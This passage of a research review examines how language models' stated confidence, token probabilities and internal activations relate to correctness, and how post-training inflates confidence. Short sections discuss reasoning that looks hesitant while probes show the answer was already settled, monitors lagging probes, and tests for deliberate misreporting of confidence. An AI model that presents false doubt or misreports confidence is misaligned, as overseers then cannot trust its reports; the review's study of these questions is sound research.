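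Attention blocking shows the route the information takes. Attention moves information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, giving each earlier token a weight. The researchers set chosen weights to zero across 12 neighboring layers and recorded how often the rating changed. They used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, because the original has over a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, and information can travel through any of them.

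| Blocked route | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer to final colon | about 10%, the same as a control | none |
| Answer to line break | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Line break to final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |

The model thus gathers information from the answer's tokens, stores it at the line break and retrieves it at the colon. This can't be the only route, since each block left about four in five ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the line break to the colon had no effect, but blocking every later token's access to the line break changed 20% of the ratings. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues warn against relying too much on null results, because information may have moved before the blocked layers.

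The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, disabling the line break did not change the rating. Information about the rating had also built up across the written reasoning, so the model could probably retrieve it from there.

### What the stored state adds to token confidence

The stored state might be just a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested this by variance partitioning, which fits several regressions to the stated number and compares their $R^2$. This is the share of the variation in the stated number that a regression accounts for, here on answers held out from fitting. One regression used token probabilities and another used both token probabilities and line-break activations. The unique contribution of the activations is the difference:

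$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{token}}.$$

Stated confidence reflects more than the token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and minimum log probability, together predicted stated confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.10. Adding the activations from layer 40 raised the $R^2$ to 0.48.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Variance partitioning only partly supports this conclusion, because it measures how well the activations predict the stated confidence, not whether that confidence is accurate. The extra 0.38 could include a preference for familiar names or a habit of rating some topics highly. On the trivia questions, stated confidence was a slightly worse signal than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared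 with 0.75.

The researchers also intervened at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token. This did not change stated confidence, which suggests that the model evaluates a free-text answer only after producing it.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model can evaluate the options in a multiple-choice question before it answers, because the prompt lists them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before the answer. They used questions from SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. The probes predicted stated confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.39 and token confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.58.

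The activations predicted stated confidence and token confidence partly independently. They added 0.27 to the $R^2$ for stated confidence in a regression that already included token confidence, and 0.45 to the $R^2$ for token confidence in one that already included stated confidence. The two signals correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 across the models tested. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues infer that both are incomplete readouts of a richer internal state. But a probe for that state predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token confidence.

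They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its token confidence from the first round predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty or any other factor they tested. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain. When the prompt gave an explicit confidence threshold for answering, GPT-4o adjusted to it but abstained too often. For example, when its token confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

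In a causal test on Gemma 3 27B, the model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest steering toward high confidence. The researchers built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining, so steering along it should change how often the model abstains, whether or not the direction represents confidence more generally.

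In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), stated confidence predicted whether a model would show or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Each of the eight models answered a question and rated its answer before learning that it could withhold the answer from the user. The AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for this decision than for correctness, compared with a difference of 0.015 for token confidence in the four non-reasoning models. In all four, stated confidence helped predict withholding even after accounting for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

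A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, its ratings will predict that decision better than they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

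The wording of the prompts may account for some of this. For both the rating and the later decision, the model judges an answer it has already given, whereas token confidence comes from generating the answer. But there is similar evidence in the activations. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes used nearly unrelated directions in the activations.

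### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had found a similar separation in three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They mainly studied base models. They prompted each model either to solve a problem or only to rate how likely it was to solve it. One probe predicted accuracy, the share of 50 attempts at a question that were correct, and another predicted stated confidence. Both used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence on held-out questions.

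A linear probe's weights form a vector, so two probes can be compared by the angle between their vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a probe for accuracy has weights (3, 4) and a probe for stated confidence has weights (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and moving the activations along one direction also raises the other probe's reading. If the second probe has weights (4, −3) instead, the cosine is 0, and the model's activations can move along the direction for stated confidence without changing the accuracy probe's reading.

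Miao and Ungar found a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. That alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in 3,500 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Questions that score high on one probe can also tend to score high on the other, even when the probes are orthogonal.

In a stronger test, removing ten accuracy-predicting directions from the activations left the probe for stated confidence with 96–99% of its $R^2$. Removing ten directions for stated confidence instead left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. The activations therefore represent accuracy and stated confidence mostly separately, with some overlap.

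The prompt also changed how the confidence and accuracy directions relate to each other. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed the confidence direction by subtracting the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and they computed the accuracy direction the same way. They used these differences instead of probe weights, so the results aren't comparable with the 0.04 above. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. At −0.63, high stated confidence went with activations typical of low accuracy.

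They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the effort of solving a problem gets mistaken for confidence. But their combined prompt puts the rating before the solution, so the model states its confidence before it has written any reasoning. The reversal may come from preparing to solve the problem or from the wording of the prompt. The result doesn't show what happens to stated confidence after a model has worked through a problem.

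### Moving the stated number

Miao and Ungar also tested whether the direction for stated confidence affects the output. They asked each question with eleven instructions, ranging from a warning that the model was probably wrong to encouragement to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings, then averaged the differences across questions to get a steering vector. The table shows mean stated confidence when they subtracted or added 0.75 times the vector. In the last three rows, they took the vector from a base model and applied it to its instruction-tuned version.

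| Steered model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base, on math | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral-7B, base, on math | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base, on math | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |

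The vector works, but it may represent compliance with an instruction to sound cautious or confident rather than doubt about a question, because only the instructions differed within each question.

The last three rows show that the mechanism for raising or lowering the stated number survives post-training. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that overconfidence in instruction-tuned models comes from poor readout. That explanation also requires information about accuracy to survive, which the test doesn't show because it transferred only the direction for stated confidence.

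Miao and Ungar's two-stage correction uses both kinds of information. In the first stage, the probe estimates how likely the model is to solve a given question, and isotonic regression recalibrates the estimate. The second stage steers the model's stated confidence toward the recalibrated estimate. To choose the steering strength, Miao and Ungar measured the average stated confidence on validation questions at strengths from −2 to +2. If the recalibrated estimate is 40%, they use the strength that produced an average stated confidence of 40%.

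On math problems, this correction lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The comparison favors the corrected version, because the original stated numbers had no recalibration. The correction doesn't teach the model to use its own information, since an outside probe supplies the target, and an overseer who can run the probe could use its estimate directly. Still, the result shows that the activations contain usable information about accuracy that the original stated confidence did not reflect.

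In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce inflated confidence scores. They took wrong answers to which a model had given high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high scores over low ones. They then traced which components caused the difference in two 3-billion-parameter models. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the preference.

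Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were usually the same across question sets. They responded to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. This is consistent with poor readout, since a number based on the model's factual knowledge should depend more on the question. Steering the top ten components lowered ECE on one set of trivia questions from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama-3.2-3B. But, as with recalibration, a lower ECE doesn't show that the model got better at recognizing its errors.

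### Answers the activations reveal before the text does

Reasoning models can show a similar gap in the text they write before answering. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. At successive points in the written reasoning, a probe predicted the model's final choice from the activations up to that point. A second language model, the monitor, read the same text and identified the final answer if the text had indicated one.

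On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the model's final answer from the start, long before the monitor could. In one example, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final choice a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the probe and the monitor started near chance and improved together, though GPT-OSS still showed some gap between them.

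The written doubts at least partly reflected internal uncertainty. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of reasoning steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in all other responses. But depending on the model and the questions, such steps came before a shift in the probe's prediction, after it, or with no clear relation to it.

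These probes predict which answer the model will give, so a reading of 90% for option B doesn't mean that B has a 90% chance of being right. A model can settle early on a wrong answer. The monitor could also wait until the text pointed to an answer, so part of the gap exists only because models don't state their answer first. Long, hesitant reasoning doesn't prove to an overseer that the model was undecided.

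### Can stated confidence be both real self-evaluation and inaccurate?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe stated confidence as sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely unrelated to accuracy. The two groups' experiments differ in several ways.

| | Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 to 27 billion parameters, all with post-training | 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly base models |
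| Main questions | Trivia | Math problems |
| Time of the rating | After the answer | Before the answer, or without one |
| Activations used | Line break after the answer | End of the prompt, before any answer |
| Stated confidence compared with | Token probabilities of the answer | Share of 50 attempts that were correct |

The last row removes much of the conflict. A model can use more than token probabilities to evaluate its answer and still evaluate it badly. Kumaran's later results fit this reading. In them, stated confidence reflects an internal state that predicts what the model will do with its answer but is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

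The timing of the rating also matters. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the model rated its chances of answering correctly before it had answered. The state that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found at the line break didn't exist yet, so the two studies may have examined different mechanisms. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe likewise measured how hard a question was for the model, not whether a particular answer was right.

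Model size probably explains less. Small models often state high numbers indiscriminately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a simple percentage. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small models stated numbers 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test. But Qwen 2.5 7B, also in that size range, had an ECE of only 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65 when Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence in trivia answers using ten named classes, so the response scale and the questions must matter too.

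To test this directly, researchers could have one model rate its confidence before and after answering each question in a single set, and train probes for accuracy and stated confidence at both points. If the two probes' directions were closer together after the answer than before it, timing would explain much of the disagreement.

### Which explanations the experiments can separate

Lost information is a plausible explanation for Gemma 3 27B's results on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. The probe's AUROC for correctness was only 0.59, so a better readout of those activations would have had little information to use. On math problems, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's activations predicted accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.55, so an explanation that fits one model and set of questions may not fit another.

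A probe's poor performance doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activations. In experiments by Boppana and colleagues, probes that used a single token performed near chance, while probes that combined many tokens could predict the model's answer.

Poor readout is the explanation with the most direct support. It predicts that a probe will find information about correctness that the stated number lacks, and that the stated number can be changed without changing what the model knows. Miao and Ungar observed both. To show poor readout in another model, an overseer would have to recalibrate the stated number on the same labels as the probe and check that the probe still ranks answers better than the stated number does. The term may suggest that a mechanism broke when none ever existed, since the model, unlike the probe, may never have been trained to turn this information into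 a number.

None of these experiments tests for deliberate misreporting. The simplest prediction of deliberate misreporting is that activations indicate a likely error while the text expresses confidence, and poor readout predicts the same thing. Boppana and colleagues explain their models' hesitant reasoning without assuming any intent to mislead. In their account, training rewards a correct final answer but does little to encourage the model to disclose early that it has settled on one.

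To find evidence of misreporting, researchers would have to change the model's incentive to report high confidence while keeping the question and answer the same. For example, they could tell the model that the user will discard any answer rated below 80%. If the stated confidence rose while probe confidence stayed the same, misreporting would become more plausible, although a learned habit of writing high numbers after such instructions would produce the same result.

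Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues propose testing whether an instruction to respond confidently changes the state stored after the answer or only the final step, where the model writes the number. A change in the stored state would mean that the instruction had altered the model's evaluation of its answer. If only the later activations changed, the model would have made the same evaluation and reported it differently.

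## What RLHF and other post-training do to each signal

The chat and reasoning models people use have all gone through post-training. None of the usual stages is designed to calibrate confidence, so any effect they have on confidence is a side effect, and it differs from signal to signal.

### Why rewarding correct answers concentrates token probability

Suppose a model keeps meeting questions that it can't tell apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. The model answers A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is

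$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p.$$

The expected reward rises with $p$, the probability of answering A, up to $p = 1$, so the best strategy is to answer A every time. That earns an average of 0.6 per question, while answering A only 60% of the time earns 0.52. The token confidence of A is then 1.0 under the best strategy, although A is right only 60% of the time.

Pretraining has a different optimum. If 60% of the training texts continue with A and 40% with B, a model that gives A probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. As long as the texts reflect how often A is true, the model becomes calibrated as a side effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this reasoning from single tokens to the meanings of whole answers. The theory predicts calibration after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, on questions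 like those in the training data, if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or RLVR, but doesn't rule it out.

RLHF follows the same arithmetic, with scores from a reward model in place of right and wrong. If A scores slightly higher than B on average, the model earns most by always giving A. Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a penalty of weight $\beta$ and a model that starts at 0.6, the best $p$ satisfies

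$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\; e^{0.2/\beta}.$$

A strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) leaves $p$ at 0.65, and a weaker one ($\beta = 0.1$) raises it to 0.92. Under the weaker penalty, an answer that is right 90% of the time and starts at 0.9 ends above 0.9999. Both scores are too high but still in the right order, so recalibration could correct them. Without a penalty, both would go to 1.0 and their order would be lost.

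Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer a more general proof that under a right-or-wrong reward, with nothing to encourage variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This claim is slightly too strong, because a model that splits its probability between two correct responses earns the same reward. Their account of how overconfidence spreads is more useful. Training on questions with known answers makes the model very sure of its answers to those questions, and it then assigns high probabilities to its answers to similar new questions, even when they are wrong.

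### The case against reading token probabilities as beliefs

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that token probabilities were never a good measure of what a model estimates to be true. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. After the words "The coin landed on", the probability of "heads" should match how often people write "heads" there, and language models lean toward "heads" even for a fair coin. When a prompt asks for a prediction, the most accurate policy is to say "heads" every time, which means a probability of 1.0. One set of token probabilities can't match the frequency in text, the best prediction policy and the true 0.6 chance of heads all at once. Post-training moves it away from the frequency in text and toward the best prediction policy.

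The argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning. If the example responses come from people or models that always give their best guess, a model that imitates them perfectly will also say "heads" every time. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore concentrate the probabilities even though it uses the same loss as pretraining, because the data have changed.

Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants a probability should ask the model to report one, unless someone has trained a separate estimator. A model can answer "heads" and still report 60% confidence. Stated confidence is therefore the right kind of output, but the number may still be inaccurate because the same post-training shapes it. Token probabilities can still be useful to an overseer, who can test whether they rank answers well and recalibrate them.

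### Token confidence before and after post-training

The first evidence on RLHF came from comparing released models. Tian and colleagues cite the Anthropic study by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) as early signs that RLHF might harm calibration. They compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version and found that the chat version's probabilities were generally less calibrated and worse for choosing which answers to keep.

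Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among samples in these chat models. On science exam questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.056 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability each, compared with 0.219 for agreement among ten samples. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence also had the lower ECE on trivia (0.071 against 0.151), but agreement was better for choosing which answers to keep. Both signals were measured after RLHF, so this comparison doesn't show that RLHF improved stated confidence.

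RLVR has a more direct test. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several responses to each problem and computes for each one

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and training makes the responses more or less likely accordingly.

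On problems from the 2024 AIME, a math competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improves during such training, which can lower ECE even if the model becomes more overconfident on its errors. Ma and colleagues therefore counted only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and found that this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

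Ma and colleagues call the quantity "predicted confidence", but they work with both stated and token confidence. It is almost certainly not the raw product of the token probabilities in a full solution, which would be far below 0.88 after a few hundred tokens. The run shows that RLVR made one model more overconfident, but the measure may be either stated confidence or a normalized token score.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a sign of concentration that doesn't depend on any confidence score. On competition math problems, a model with 2,400 steps of RLVR did better than its pre-RLVR version when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. This would be expected if RLVR makes the favored answers more likely and the rarer ones too unlikely to turn up.

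Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tracked token confidence through each stage of Tülu 3, a public training recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR to the base model Llama-3.1-8B. DPO (direct preference optimization) is a common substitute for RLHF that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They asked each version of the model the same 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers with a length-normalized token confidence of at least 0.95. The error rates in the fourth column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

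| Stage | Confident and right (share of all questions) | Confident and wrong (share of all questions) | Error rate among confident answers | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became 13.7 times as common. Much of that increase comes from the model being confident more often, since confident right answers also nearly quadrupled. If an overseer accepted every answer with confidence above 0.95, the error rate among accepted answers would roughly triple. The change starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with Wagner and Abend's argument, and every later stage adds to it.

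A second recipe, based on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. After supervised fine-tuning, the number of confident errors fell from 186 to 13, but only because the model had begun to answer in full sentences, whose many ordinary words bring the average token probability below 0.95. Huang and colleagues instead cite the entropy of the first token, which fell from 3.15 to 1.98. But the first token of a full sentence is often a word like "The", so its entropy is a poor measure of how sure the model is of the fact. The table above is better evidence because answers in the Tülu 3 recipe stayed at about three tokens throughout.

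The same researchers compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after tuning. Part of the increase comes from the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. They attribute most of it to the changed weights, because confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common when tuned models got the base model's plain prompt. But their counts suggest a smaller role for the weights, since removing the template reduced the increase to about half its size for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for Llama-3-8B.

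The effect has the same direction throughout the paper, but its reported sizes also call for caution because the tables are inconsistent. For the Llama-3.1-8B base model, different tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors on what should be the same questions. Instruction-tuned models are less accurate than base models in one table and more accurate in another.

Sampling again doesn't reliably expose tuned models' confident errors. In 68.4% of these errors, repeated samples gave the same wrong answer, so agreement between samples would have suggested that the answer was correct.

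*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found the same movement toward extremes in two-way judgments. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock measured the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones.

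Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal judge's log-odds by $\ln 16 = 2.77$. The base models moved too little (0.18 to 1.40), and five of the six post-trained models moved too much (3.67 to 10.93). The size of the overreaction depended on the wording, but numbers that behave this way are hard to treat as probabilities.

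### How RLHF raises stated confidence

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Nothing in this loss checks whether an answer's expressed certainty was justified. If raters tend to prefer answers that sound sure, the reward model learns to score that tone highly.

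Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took answers from a benchmark of preference pairs and appended a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then gave the reward models two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score. These models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when raters had rejected the answer. When the preferred answer in a pair had a low score and the rejected answer had a high one, the models gave the rejected answer a higher reward much more often than they did without scores.

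The same study comes closest to a controlled experiment on RLHF. The researchers took supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained them further with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Across six question sets, accuracy generally improved, but stated confidence became less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so rescaling alone would not undo the damage.

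The bias toward high scores can't fully explain this result, because the prompts in that PPO run never asked for a confidence score. The reward model had no numbers to favor. A more likely route is that training rewarded a confident tone in ordinary answers and that this carried over to the numbers the models gave later. Leng and colleagues didn't test this. (They went on to design rewards that improve calibration.)

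Later work mostly supports the idea that reward models penalize doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes a study in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave negative scores to those expressing doubt. By that account, RLHF would discourage "I think" without particularly encouraging "I'm certain". *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models penalize hedged answers even when they are correct, and that a length penalty makes this worse by removing the hedges. The paper doesn't test the claim directly and covers only one reward model and one trained model.

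The bias doesn't appear in all preference data. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a collection of responses about images, with ratings by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, and "appears to" was 1.85 times as common. A model trained on these ratings might learn to hedge more, whether or not it had reason to. So whether training increases or reduces hedging depends on the rater, and probably also on the task.

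### Stated and token confidence in 30 models

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the two signals, on 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, they compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option, using at most 200 examples for each of the five largest tasks. On two tasks with free-text answers, they compared stated confidence with semantic entropy over five samples.

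For individual classification questions, the average correlation between stated and token confidence was 0.135, so one signal accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. An overseer who has only a model's stated confidence in an answer therefore learns almost nothing about its token confidence in that answer.

Averages make the two signals appear to agree more than they do. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each signal within each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. Much of this correlation arises because instruction-tuned models score higher on both signals than base models. The correlation was 0.26 among base models and practically zero among instruction-tuned models.

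Paired tests on base and instruction-tuned models gave these results:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated and token confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | 0.000000025 |

Instruction tuning was thus associated with clearly worse calibration of stated confidence, although the two signals may have moved together slightly more from question to question. Both can be true because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If a model states 0.90 when its token confidence is 0.5 and 0.95 when it is 0.6, the two signals are perfectly correlated, but both stated numbers can still be far too high.

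Zhang and colleagues explain most of their results by how widely each signal spreads. Small base models mostly stated 8 or 10 out of 10, which leaves little room for the number to follow anything. Larger base models used more of the scale, and their stated confidence followed token confidence more closely. In instruction-tuned models the correlation stayed flat or fell with size, and there the token probabilities were the bottleneck, because they crowded near 1. (Praise or criticism in the prompt also raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to token confidence.)

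The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, but with only eight tasks the trend wasn't reliable. One exception was a task about humorous misspellings of names, which had low accuracy and a high correlation. On that task, both signals may have reflected how familiar a name looked rather than whether the answer was right. On the two free-text tasks, stated confidence was usually more strongly linked to semantic entropy in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. The near-zero correlation between the averages above therefore doesn't mean that post-training removes all agreement between the signals.

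The base and instruction-tuned models received different prompts, which weakens the comparison and affects the ECE result most. Base models can't reliably follow a formatting instruction, so their prompts contained two worked examples, while instruction-tuned models received the format as a rule. Worked examples show a model which numbers to write, and Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of example scores changes the results. Some of the gap between 0.191 and 0.287 may come from the prompts rather than the training.

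### Probes and the readout after post-training

A probe trained on the new model's activations can show whether post-training removed information or only changed how the model uses it. Laubrock's authorship judgments are a good test because the right answer is known for every text. Probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, base or post-trained. Their median AUROC was about 0.83 for short chat messages and above 0.95 for newspaper articles and textbook summaries. (Laubrock reports a sensitivity measure, $d'$, and these AUROCs follow from it by $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.)

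The models' own answers were mostly close to chance, and several models ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers somewhat worse, lowering $d'$ by an average of 0.34, which would take a model from an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.41. The average fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two, and single comparisons often changed with the wording of the prompt.

For negated statements, post-training had the opposite effect. Laubrock asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true and computed the ranking from the probabilities of "True" and "False", which is close to applying P(True) to a supplied statement.

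| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | no checkpoint | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | no checkpoint | 1.00 |

In each of these base models, a probe could separate true from false statements almost perfectly, but the model's answers reflected that information poorly or, in Apertus, in reverse. The models probably answered according to whether the city and country belong together, ignoring the word "not". A probe trained on simple statements made the same mistake in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models. The other two base models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, already judged the statements perfectly, leaving no errors for post-training to correct. The Gemma base models gave "True" and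 "False" a combined probability of less than a third, so their figures are less certain.

In the models whose developers released every training stage, supervised fine-tuning repaired the answers about negated statements before any preference training. To find where in the network this change occurred, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. From about the middle layer onward, copying activations from the part of the prompt after the statement was enough to repair the answers. In earlier layers, copying OLMo 2's activations at the statement itself produced up to 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had also changed how that model represents a negated statement.

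The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment improved and the other didn't. The Tülu 3 data, which OLMo 2 also used, contained 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false. Laubrock found none that asked whether a person or an AI had written a text.

Laubrock then tested directly how the training data affected the answers. In every version of the experiment, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and in one version he added 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. The added examples raised the AUROC of the answers from 0.48 to 0.94 on newspaper articles and from 0.47 to 0.84 on textbook summaries. On chat messages, the AUROC fell from 0.51 to 0.34, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat in the same way.

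A small amount of training can therefore connect existing information to a model's answers, and that connection can lead to wrong answers on another kind of text. If confidence works similarly, a model that learns from trivia questions which internal features go with right answers could misjudge whether its answers to medical questions are right. This is a conjecture, because Laubrock didn't study a model's confidence in its own answers.

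### Reusing an old probe or fitting a new one

After a model update, an overseer can keep the old probe or train a new one on fresh labels. A new probe's accuracy shows whether the information is still available. The old probe's accuracy also depends on whether the updated model stores that information in the same directions.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured both on OLMo models. Their task gives the model a list of word pairs, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", followed by distracting text, and then asks which word was paired with "lock". A probe predicts the right word from the activations at the end of the question.

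In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference. The model's errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, and the accuracy of a probe fitted at each stage rose from 0.787 to 0.953. DPO and RLVR then changed little, with 49 and 48 errors. (The code behind some of the OLMo 2 figures isn't public.)

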